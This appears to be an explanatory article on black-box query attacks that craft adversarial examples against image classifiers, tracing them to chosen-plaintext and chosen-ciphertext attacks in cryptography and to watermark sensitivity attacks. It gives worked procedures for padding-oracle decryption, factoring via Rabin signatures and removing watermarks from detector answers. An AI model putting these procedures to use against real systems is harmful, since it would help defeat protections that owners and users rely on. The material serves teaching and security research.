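# Query attacks on classifiers: adversarial examples from black-box access, and their roots in cryptography

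## What is a query attack on a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the classifier and uses its outputs to find a slight change to one particular input that makes the classifier get that input wrong. The attacker never sees the numbers inside the model. Cryptographers study an attacker with similar powers. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can get texts of their choice encrypted and tries to break the cipher from the results.

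Much of the published work is on images. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *SoK* and found 164 attacks on image classifiers that work without access to the model's internals, all from the ten years to 2023.

A classifier is a function whose input is a vector x, a list of numbers. For a photograph, each number is the brightness of one colour at one pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes one score for each class from this list, and its label is the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the scores as a vector F(x) whose entries add up to 1, and the label C(x) as the position of the largest entry. If an image scores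 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", its label is "cat". F depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. A neural network can have many millions of them.

### Adversarial examples and their size

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which defined it through a minimisation. Given an image x and a label l that the classifier does not give it, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation r for which the classifier labels x + r as l and x + r is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This is the targeted version, because the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The untargeted version is easier because any wrong label will do.

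Finding the exact minimum is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it, as do later practical attacks. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, since there may be a closer adversarial example that the attack missed. These bounds can be very low. Carlini and Wagner made a well-known ImageNet network mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which nobody can see.

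The smallest perturbation depends on how size is measured, usually with a norm. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the changed input, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and an attacker changes it to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity norm is 0.04. If a second attacker instead adds 0.03 to all three original pixels, the perturbation has a larger L2 norm, about 0.052, but a smaller L-infinity norm, 0.03.

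The difference grows with the size of the image. A change of 0.05 to every number in a 224-by-224 colour image has an L-infinity norm of 0.05, but its L2 norm is about 19. A result in one norm therefore does not automatically hold in the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm accurately measures what people notice. Researchers use them because they are simple and because earlier work used them.

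### Why an attacker with the gradient needs no search

The gradient of a score lists, for each input number, the rate at which the score rises as that number rises. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is twice the first pixel, minus the second, plus three times the third. The gradient is then (2, −1, 3) everywhere. An attacker who knows the gradient and can change each pixel by at most 0.03 does not need trial and error to lower the score. Lowering the first and third pixels by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 reduces the score by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.18, the largest reduction possible within the limit.

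With three pixels this effect is modest, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of pixels. If there are n input numbers, the weights have average size m and each input can change by at most ε, a perturbation can move the score by up to ε × m × n, while its L-infinity norm stays at ε. For example, if m is 0.01 and ε is one brightness level out of 255, the score for an ImageNet-sized input can shift by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all equal in size, a typical random perturbation shifts the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less.

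Unlike a weighted sum, a neural network has a gradient that differs from one input to the next, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the same move to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, by backpropagation (the procedure also used to train the network), and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction the gradient indicates. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. Later methods produce smaller perturbations by taking many small steps and calculating the direction of each from a newly computed gradient.

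Random changes to an image are a poor substitute for following the gradient. On the same digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every training image, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors. An attacker without access to the gradient can learn which direction to change an image only from the classifier's answers.

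### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters or gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. A black-box attacker may also train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and hope that they also fool the real target.

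An oracle is a system that answers an attacker's inputs but hides its inner workings. A query is one input sent to the oracle, together with its answer. Oracles differ a good deal in what they return. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) matched the main kinds of output to commercial products of the time, and Suya and colleagues later did something similar.

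| Access | What one query returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | A score for every class | Clarifai's two-class detector of indecent images |
| Top scores | Labels and scores for the few highest classes | Google's Cloud Vision service |
| Label only | The predicted label, with no score | A face-recognition tool that returns "match" or "mismatch" |

An attack that uses the scores is called score-based. One that sees only the label is called label-only, hard-label or decision-based, though Ilyas and colleagues also use "label-only" when the attacker sees a ranked list of labels without scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids the name "oracle attack", then common for score-based methods, because it leaves unclear what information the attacker has. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*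 (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale of five steps, from the bare label up to the logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities.

A label from a classifier with two classes gives the attacker at most one bit of information. With 1,000 classes the maximum is about ten bits, but an attacker working close to one image usually sees only one or two of those labels. When there are two possible answers, the attacker gets a full bit only if both are equally likely. If 99 queries in 100 return "cat", the average answer gives about 0.08 bits.

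A vector of 1,000 scores contains far more information than a single label, but its main advantage is that scores respond to small changes. Suppose an attacker alters a few pixels and the score for "cat" drops from 0.910 to 0.908. The attacker learns that the alteration helped and roughly by how much, which measures the slope in that direction. If the oracle had returned only labels, both answers would have been "cat". Carlini and colleagues identify this as the central difficulty of the label-only setting, because without numerical outputs the attacker has no derivatives to compute and can detect only a change of label.

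Some classifiers return only the top few scores, which gives an attacker less information than all the scores but more than the label alone. In a targeted attack, if the attacker wants the classifier to answer "dog" and "dog" is not among the classes returned, the attacker has no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an image of the target class and blending in the original image step by step, keeping the target class among those returned.

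Their experiments show that attacks need many more queries when the classifier returns less information. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all scores available, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. These figures are for one family of methods in 2018, and newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. They still need more than score-based attacks, though. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks take dozens of queries, while label-only attacks take thousands.

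More information does not always make an attack better. When Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based method to the case where only the top score is visible, it beat the previous best attack for that case but usually did worse than an attack that used only the label. This is probably because researchers have neglected the top-score case. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for it, even though many commercial services return only the top score.

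### Finding the boundary by halving

The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's label changes and its two highest scores are equal. For an untargeted attack, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines a function S as the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. S is negative where the original label holds, zero on the boundary, and positive where the attack has succeeded. An attacker who sees scores can track S as it approaches zero, while one who sees only labels learns only its sign.

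The sign is enough to find a point on the boundary quickly. The attacker needs the original image, say a cat, and any image that the classifier labels differently, such as a photograph of a dog or even random noise. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The attacker first sends an equal blend of the two images. If the answer is "dog", the label changes somewhere in the half of the line nearer the cat; if it is "cat", the label changes somewhere in the half nearer the dog. The attacker then sends the blend at the middle of that half and repeats the process. Each answer halves the stretch to search, so ten queries cut it to 1/1,024 of its original length. If the two images are 80 apart in the L2 norm, ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.08, and twenty locate it to within 0.0001.

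If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere along the line, each query splits the possibilities evenly and yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Chen and colleagues set a tolerance that tightens as images get larger, but a search on an ImageNet-sized input still takes only about 26 queries. At the end, the attacker keeps the endpoint on the far side of the boundary, which the classifier still gets wrong.

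The procedure assumes that the same input always gets the same answer. If the oracle's answers are partly random, one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half and wastes every later query. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts Chen and colleagues' method to classifiers with this randomness.

The larger limitation is that halving finds the boundary along only one line, and there is no reason to expect that line to lead to the nearest part of the boundary. The blend of cat and dog at the crossing point may look like a double exposure. Brendel and colleagues note that searching along a random direction produces perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of proper attacks. An attack needs many more queries to find a good direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions than the ten it needs to find the boundary along one line.

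### Why queries are the measure of cost

The number of queries is a more useful measure of an attack than its running time, which depends heavily on the attacker's hardware. For that reason, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) left running time out of their threat model in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* and counted queries. The classifier's owner can also charge for queries, limit them or check them for signs of an attack. Clarifai's detector cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after a free allowance, and Chen and colleagues reported a limit of 1,800 requests a minute at Google's service in 2019. At those rates, an attack of 11,550 queries costs under $30 and takes six or seven minutes, while one of 2.7 million costs about $6,500 and takes 25 hours. The larger attack also gives the owner more time and more suspiciously similar images from which to detect it.

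In some cases, the number of queries hardly matters. Someone who owns a self-driving car can take it apart and feed its vision system as many inputs as they like. An attacker can also freely query a model that runs on their own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the parameters.

Elsewhere the attacker has a query budget, the number of queries they may make, as well as a limit on the size of the perturbation. Recent papers define success by both limits. In *GuidedRay* (2026), for instance, an attack must produce the target label and stay within the perturbation limit, using at most Q queries. Experimenters tend to fix one of the two quantities and report the other. Ilyas and colleagues fixed the perturbation limit and counted queries, while Chen and colleagues fixed the number of queries and measured the distance from the original image. After 20,000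 label-only queries per image against an ImageNet network, Chen and colleagues reported a median L2 distance of 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones.

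## How did cryptography come to study attackers who ask questions?

The idea of an attacker who chooses the questions came into cryptography from military radar. After the Second World War, engineers developed "identification friend or foe" systems to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The radar sends a challenge, the aircraft encrypts it with a secret key and returns the result, and the radar checks the reply. But while the aircraft is over enemy territory, the enemy can also send challenges and study the replies to work out the key. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, traced the chosen-plaintext attack to this problem.

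### The ladder of attacks on a cipher

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext. Diffie and Hellman assumed that the attacker knows how the cipher works but not the key, and they ranked attacks by what else the attacker has. The strongest attack on their list was chosen plaintext, in which the attacker picks messages and sees their ciphertexts. Later cryptographers added chosen ciphertext, in which the attacker can also pick ciphertexts and see them decrypted.

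| Attack | What the attacker has | How it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | Intercepted ciphertexts | Someone listens in on a radio link |
| Known plaintext | Ciphertexts together with their plaintexts | A company encrypts a press release and later publishes it |
| Chosen plaintext | The encryption of any message the attacker picks | A competitor encrypts the attacker's proposal to send it to headquarters |
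| Chosen ciphertext | The decryption, or part of it, of any ciphertext the attacker picks | A server reveals whether a message decrypted properly |

An attacker who has only ciphertext has to rely on the statistics of the language, such as the frequency of "e", which makes up 13% of the letters in English text. Being able to choose the plaintext can make the attack trivial. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, the attacker can learn the whole key with one query by asking for the encryption of the alphabet.

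Attacks that let the attacker choose questions can also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) made this distinction for digital signatures, which a signer produces with a secret key and anyone can check with a public key. In the weakest chosen-message attack, the attacker chooses a list of messages to be signed without regard to the public key. A stronger attacker tailors the list to that key, and an adaptive attacker can also tailor each message to the signatures received so far. Goldwasser and colleagues considered the adaptive attack realistic because a notary has to sign almost any document people bring. The search for a decision boundary by halving is adaptive in the same sense.

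### A signature scheme that one question can break

A system can withstand one kind of attack and fail against another. The classic example in Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (1991) is a signature scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The signer chooses two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To sign a number M, the signer finds a number whose square leaves the remainder M when divided by n. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it. Finding such square roots without the primes is provably as hard as factoring n, so an attacker who has only the public key cannot sign a given message without a way to factor n.

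An attacker who can ask for signatures does much better. They pick a random number x, square it, and ask the signer to sign the remainder after division by n. That remainder normally has four square roots, and the signer cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If n = 77 and x = 10, for example, the square is 100, the remainder is 23, and its four roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the signer returns 32, the attacker adds it to 10 and computes the greatest common divisor of 42 and 77, which is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 45 yields the other prime, 11, while 10 and 67 reveal nothing. Each request therefore has a one in two chance of revealing the primes, which let the attacker sign anything. The chance that ten requests in a row all fail is less than one in a thousand.

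Goldwasser and colleagues explained why the security proof leads to the attack. The proof that forging is as hard as factoring gives a method for factoring n with a forger's help, and an attacker can use that method with the real signer in place of the forger. Cryptographers had concluded that no scheme could both have such a proof and resist chosen-message attacks. Rabin suggested adding random padding to each message before signing it, which blocks the attack but also invalidates the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues solved the problem by putting an extra random number in each public key. Their factoring method needs forgeries for values of this number that the attacker picks, but the real signer signs for only one fixed value.

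### Decrypting a message from error reports

Cryptographers often regarded chosen-ciphertext attacks as a theoretical weakness, since the attacks seemed to require a device that decrypts whatever the attacker sends. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that a server's error messages can be enough for such an attack. The easiest attack of this kind to follow is the padding oracle attack in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002).

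Suppose a cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes. In CBC, a common way of using such a cipher, the sender XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block and then encrypts the result. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so XORing twice with the same byte restores the original. The receiver decrypts each block and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block to recover the plaintext. To fill the last block, the sender adds one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, three of value 3, and so on. The receiver reports an error if this padding is wrong, so an attacker can use the receiver as an oracle that reveals whether a ciphertext's padding is valid.

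An attacker who has intercepted a block y sends the receiver a made-up block r followed by y. The receiver decrypts y to 16 hidden bytes, XORs them with r and checks the padding. The attacker tries the 256 possible values for the last byte of r until the receiver accepts, which usually means the last byte of the result is 1. If the receiver accepts when the last byte of r is 74, the last hidden byte is 74 XOR 1, or 75. If the ciphertext block before y in the original message ended in 34, the last byte of the plaintext is 75 XOR 34, or 105, the code for "i".

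To get the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of r to 73, which makes the last decrypted byte 2. They then try values for the second-to-last byte of r until the receiver accepts again, which means the second-to-last decrypted byte is also 2. Repeating this with padding of three 3s, four 4s and so on recovers the rest of the block.

Each byte takes at most 256 trials and 128 on average, so the 16-byte block takes at most 4,096 and typically about 2,048. A few extra queries rule out the cases where the receiver accepted a longer padding by chance. Guessing all 16 bytes at once would take up to 2^128 attempts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The attacker needs far fewer because the oracle lets them check one byte at a time, and they recover the block without learning the key.

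In practice, the attack's success depends on what the receiver does after an error. Vaudenay found that WTLS, a security protocol for mobile phones, sent its decryption warnings unencrypted and usually kept the session open, so an attacker could read the warnings and keep guessing. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, ended the session at the first padding error, so the attacker had only one guess per session and a 1-in-256 chance of getting the last byte.

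Vaudenay also attacked HCBC, an encryption mode whose designers had proved it secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. With a padding oracle, he could recover part of its secret key. The proof was correct but covered only attackers without such an oracle. He proposed checking that a message is authentic before checking its padding, so that the receiver rejects forged ciphertexts without revealing anything about their padding.

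### How much a yes or a no is worth

The other classic case is Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA, a public-key system in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. RSA encrypts a message m by raising it to a public power e and taking the remainder after dividing by a public number n. If an attacker multiplies the ciphertext by s^e, the result decrypts to s times the message. With a toy key of n = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 31 by 2^3 and taking the remainder gives 17, which decrypts to 8.

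Under the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, a correctly padded message begins with the bytes 0 and 2, so the number it represents lies in a narrow, known range. Whenever the server accepts a multiplied ciphertext, the attacker learns that the remainder of s × m divided by n lies in that range. This rules out most of the remaining candidates for m.

Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about a million (2^20) queries for a 1,024-bit key. By his formula, the attacker uses nearly all of them to get the first few acceptances, because a random ciphertext passes only about once in 364,000 tries. Once the candidates form a single interval, the attacker can choose multipliers that pass about once in 11 tries. Each pass then halves the interval, so this last phase takes only about 11,000 queries.

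Yes-or-no answers are enough in these attacks because each answer narrows the search, though the rates differ widely. Halving a line to find a decision boundary yields one bit per query. The padding oracle attack yields 128 bits in about 2,048 queries, or a sixteenth of a bit per query, and Bleichenbacher's attack averages roughly a thousandth of a bit. If a "no" rules out only one possibility, querying is hardly better than guessing. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that a learner who can ask only whether a particular n-bit string is the hidden one may need 2^n − 1 queries, which for a 128-bit key amounts to trying every key.

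### Codebreaking and learning as "sister fields"

Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, called machine learning and cryptanalysis "sister fields". A codebreaker tries to find out which decryption function from a known family someone is using, much as a learner tries to find out which function from a known class produced the examples. The secret key corresponds to the learner's target function, and the set of possible keys corresponds to the class of possible functions. Known plaintexts correspond to examples, and chosen plaintexts or ciphertexts correspond to the membership queries in Angluin's work on machine learning. Diffie and Hellman had already compared codebreaking to the engineering problem of identifying an unknown system, which can be done passively or actively. They added that cryptographers, unlike engineers, want systems that are hard to identify.

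In a membership query, the learner picks an input and asks whether it belongs to the unknown set. Angluin's example is a learner who does not know the rules of poker and asks whether one hand beats another. She also defined the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and, if it is wrong, receives an input on which it fails. With both kinds of query, a learner can exactly identify any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The learner can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker can make membership queries by sending inputs to a classifier, but nobody answers equivalence queries.

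Codebreaking and machine learning usually require different degrees of accuracy. A codebreaker usually wants the exact key, because the functions used in ciphers have no good approximations. A learner who sees only random examples normally settles for an approximation, while one who can ask questions normally aims to identify the function exactly. Rivest also described a type of cipher for which an approximation is enough, since a learner who predicts its secret function correctly 99% of the time can decrypt 99% of the message. An attacker who wants an adversarial example needs less than any of these, only one input that fools the classifier, and may find it without learning the classifier.

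### Functions that stay hidden from anyone who asks

If a cipher is secure, its decryption function must be hard to learn. Leslie Valiant used this connection in the 1984 paper that founded the modern theory of learnability. He relied on pseudorandom functions, which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had shown how to build from any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). Anyone who knows a pseudorandom function's short key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell it from a random function, even after asking for its values at many chosen inputs. A learner who could predict its value at a new input could tell the two apart, because a random function's values at new inputs can't be predicted better than by chance. So if one-way functions exist, some functions that small circuits can compute cannot be learned efficiently, even approximately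 and even with queries.

General circuits are very powerful, so this left open whether simpler functions are learnable. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989, Kearns and Valiant treated an eavesdropper on a public-key system as a learner. Because the encryption key is public, she can encrypt messages of her choice to produce as many pairs of ciphertext and plaintext as she wants. If she could learn the decryption function from these pairs, she could read everyone's messages. Kearns and Valiant simplified decryption until it could be carried out by logical formulas, finite automata and shallow threshold circuits (a basic kind of neural network). If the ciphers are secure, none of these classes can be learned efficiently from random examples.

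Their argument does not cover a learner who can ask questions, because an eavesdropper cannot have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted. Such questions can help a learner, since finite automata become learnable with them. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), extended the argument to learners who can make queries by starting from a stronger cipher, which Naor and Yung had recently designed to withstand chosen-ciphertext attacks. The cipher encrypts single bits, and the unknown set consists of the ciphertexts that decrypt to 1. A learner makes a membership query by asking whether a given ciphertext is in this set, which amounts to asking for its decryption.

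The proof turns any successful learner into a codebreaker. The codebreaker runs the learner and supplies everything it needs:

- When the learner makes a membership query, the codebreaker requests the decryption of that ciphertext and passes on the answer.
- When the learner needs a random example, the codebreaker tosses a coin, encrypts the result with the public key, and hands over the ciphertext with its bit.
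- When the learner is ready to predict, the codebreaker gives it the ciphertext to be broken and uses the prediction as the decryption.

If the learner is right three times out of four, so is the codebreaker. But when a cipher withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks, an efficient codebreaker can be right only very slightly more than half the time, so no such learner can exist.

The result applies to any class of functions that can express the decryption function. Angluin and Kharitonov showed that this includes logical formulas, even if each variable appears at most three times, as well as shallow threshold circuits and context-free grammars. But formulas in which each variable appears only once are learnable with queries. So is a single finite automaton, though the set of strings that several automata all accept is not.

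They used digital signatures to prove a weaker result about formulas written as an AND of ORs or an OR of ANDs. If a learner cannot learn these formulas without queries, queries do not help. The proof attaches a signature to each example and has the function return 0 whenever the signature is invalid, so a learner who cannot forge signatures gains nothing by asking about new inputs.

These theorems offer little assurance to someone defending a classifier. They show that no efficient method can learn every function in a class, but the hard functions in the proofs are built from ciphers. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to learn, and an attacker may be able to find an adversarial example without learning the network.

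### Do the assumptions still hold?

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that proofs that simple functions are unlearnable in any form still depend on cryptographic assumptions. Angluin and Kharitonov's main result assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: factoring a certain kind of product of two primes, reversing RSA encryption without the secret key, or recognising which numbers are squares modulo a product of two primes. Anyone who can factor the product can also solve the other two problems, so an efficient factoring method would undermine all three assumptions.

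No one has published a polynomial-time method of factoring on an ordinary computer. In November 2026, Google published a proposed proof, from its AI system Cogentic, of a better limit on factoring time than the one from 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the proof would lower a key exponent in the formula from 1/2 to 1/3 if it is correct, but it still needed examination, and Google had not yet released the files for checking it by computer. Polynomial time would require an exponent of 0. The best practical method already appears to run at 1/3, so the proof would improve what mathematicians can guarantee about factoring time.

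There are also rumours of a much bigger result, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. On 24 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had one. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reported that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. ASCII.jp's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見？* (2026) reported that he was almost certain that AI companies had some major cryptographic result, but less sure that it concerned factoring.

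Such an algorithm could undermine the theorems without breaking any real keys. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit number. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would take about 41 million years to factor a standard 2,048-bit key. The key would be safe, but all three assumptions would be false because n^10 is polynomial.

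Peter Shor's algorithm from the 1990s would factor large numbers quickly on a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) recounts. The algorithm does not contradict the theorems, which cover only learners with ordinary computers, but the theorems would not limit a learner who had such a quantum computer. Even if factoring were easy, Angluin and Kharitonov's method would still work with any other cipher that withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks. The list of unlearnable classes would then depend on how simple that cipher's decryption function is.

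## How were watermarks removed with a detector's yes-or-no answers?

A watermark detector is a classifier with two labels, "watermark" and "no watermark". In the late 1990s, film and electronics companies wanted to use watermarks for copy control on DVDs. Each film would carry an invisible mark, and recorders would refuse to copy any film in which they detected it. Every recorder would therefore need a detector, so anyone who bought one would own an oracle they could query as often as they liked. Manufacturers could seal the detector in a tamperproof box to protect the secret inside, but buyers would still be able to see its answers.

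### A watermark made of plus and minus ones

The patent *Device for optically scanning a record carrier* describes the basic design of a watermark and its detector. A secret pattern assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. To mark an image, the owner adds the pattern, or a small multiple of it, to the pixel values. The detector multiplies each pixel value by its entry in the pattern, adds the results, and reports a watermark if this sum, the correlation, exceeds a threshold.

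The positive and negative terms of the sum roughly cancel in an unmarked image, but adding the pattern raises every term. Suppose a greyscale image has 512 by 512 pixels, its brightness values have a standard deviation of 50, and the pattern has equally many +1s and −1s. The correlation of the unmarked image is then typically about 26,000 away from zero. Adding the pattern once changes each pixel by a single brightness level, which is invisible, but raises the correlation by 262,144.

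A four-pixel image can illustrate the attack. The original image is (100, 102, 101, 99), and the secret pattern is (+1, −1, +1, −1). Their correlation is 100 − 102 + 101 − 99 = 0. The owner adds three times the pattern to the image, which gives (103, 99, 104, 96) and raises the correlation to 12. The detector reports a watermark whenever the correlation is above 6.

### Removing the mark in five steps

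In 1997 Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz published a way to remove such a watermark using only the detector's answers, and they developed it further in 1998. It became known as the sensitivity attack, because it measures how sensitive the detector is to small changes. The patent sets out the same procedure:

1. Degrade the marked image until the detector is on the verge of changing its answer, for example by lowering the contrast or replacing pixels with grey. This test image does not have to look like the original.
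2. Change one pixel of the test image and see how the detector responds.
3. Do the same for every other pixel.
4. Combine the responses into an estimate of the secret pattern.
5. Subtract the estimate from the marked image, multiplied by the smallest factor that makes the detector report no watermark.

The first step is necessary because the marked image is too far from the decision boundary. In the example, changing one pixel by one level moves the correlation from 12 to 11 or 13, and the detector reports a watermark either way.

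The attacker therefore replaces pixels one at a time with a grey of 100. The detector still reports a watermark after the first two replacements, but not after the third. The attacker then halves the range for the third pixel and finds that the answer changes between 102 and 103. The test image is (100, 100, 102, 96), whose correlation is exactly 6. The attacker now raises each pixel in turn by one level.

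| Image sent | Correlation, which the attacker cannot see | Answer | Entry in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 100, 102, 96) | 7 | Watermark | +1 |
| (100, 101, 102, 96) | 5 | No watermark | −1 |
| (100, 100, 103, 96) | 7 | Watermark | +1 |
| (100, 100, 102, 97) | 5 | No watermark | −1 |

Subtracting the pattern once from the marked image gives (102, 100, 103, 97), with a correlation of 8, and the detector still finds the watermark. Subtracting it twice gives (101, 101, 102, 98), with a correlation of 4, and the detector no longer finds it. Every pixel is now within one level of the unmarked original, which the attacker has never seen.

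### Why N pixels take about N queries

A pattern of N signs has 2^N possible forms, too many for an attacker to guess the whole pattern at once when N is large. Cox and Linnartz argued that the attack needs only on the order of N queries, because it tests one pixel at a time. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, N is 262,144, while 2^N has 78,914 digits. The padding oracle attack gains its advantage in the same way, by checking one byte at a time.

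A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) applied this limit to watermark detectors in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*. A random pattern of N signs contains N bits, so learning all of it takes at least about N queries. The sensitivity attack comes close to this minimum.

Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, studied how hard it is to deduce the secret from a public black-box detector for a large class of watermarking schemes. El Choubassi and Moulin (2005), in *New sensitivity analysis attack*, proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges and gave their own method, which takes at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n components. A more complicated detector does not protect the watermark much better. According to *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark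 detection performance and robustness* (2006), the number of detector calls an attack needs generally grows in proportion to the size of the signal for a wide class of detectors, not only for those that use a simple correlation.

The attack also works with an imperfect estimate. If three quarters of the estimated signs are right, subtracting the estimate still lowers the correlation, because the correct pixels outnumber the wrong ones three to one. The correlation falls half as fast as it would with the true pattern, so the attacker has to subtract twice as much.

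### Giving unreliable answers near the boundary

As a remedy, the patent makes the detector answer at random when the correlation falls between a lower and an upper threshold. A fair coin toss is a poor choice because an attacker who is degrading an image learns from the first "no watermark" that the image has just passed the upper threshold. The patent therefore makes the probability of a "yes" rise smoothly from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper. If the correlation is a fraction z of the way from the lower threshold to the upper, the patent recommends a probability of ½ − ½ cos(πz).

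Suppose the band is 10,000 wide and the test image sits in the middle, where the probability is one half. Changing a pixel by 100 levels moves the probability by 1.6 percentage points. The attacker needs about 1,000 answers to reduce the random error in the estimated probability to that size, and must still test all the other pixels. According to the patent, the attacker's work increases by several orders of magnitude.

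An attacker could send the same image many times and count the answers, so the patent's method derives the random number from the image itself, and the same image always gets the same answer. An attacker can still send many slightly different images and average over those. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, assume such an attacker, who varies the start of each search so that the errors differ and can cancel out.

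They also calculated how much accuracy a designer loses by making the detector harder to probe. Their detector deliberately uses a slightly wrong statistical model of images, which makes its answers less accurate but also less informative to an attacker. In their example, the most accurate detector has an error bound of 0.09% on a signal of 1,000 components. A less accurate one has a bound of 0.14% but gives the attacker about an eighth as much information per measurement, so the attacker needs about eight times as many measurements to estimate the watermark equally well. This helps the designer, but the number of queries still grows only in proportion to the size of the signal. Other work, including *Are you threatening me?* (2014), studies detectors that can detect when someone is probing them.

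### An attack for detectors of any kind

The original attack was designed for detectors that compute a correlation, and newer schemes hid their marks in more complicated ways. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) introduced a version that needs no knowledge of how the detector works. The attacker looks for the shortest perturbation that moves the marked image across the decision boundary. Almost the same minimisation later defined adversarial examples for neural networks.

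A yes or a no has no gradient, but the distance to the boundary does, and the attacker can measure that distance by halving. The attack uses this in the following loop:

1. Choose a random direction t. Multiply it by larger and larger factors until the detector stops reporting a watermark, then halve the interval to find the factor β at which x + βt lies on the boundary.
2. Compute the squared length of βt, which is the squared distance to the boundary in that direction.
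3. Change one component of t by a tiny amount, such as 0.001, and measure the squared distance again. The difference divided by 0.001 estimates one component of the gradient. Do the same for the other components.
4. Move t against the gradient. If the new direction does not lead to a nearer point on the boundary, shorten the step by 30% and try again.
5. Stop if the image is good enough. Otherwise, repeat the loop from the new direction.

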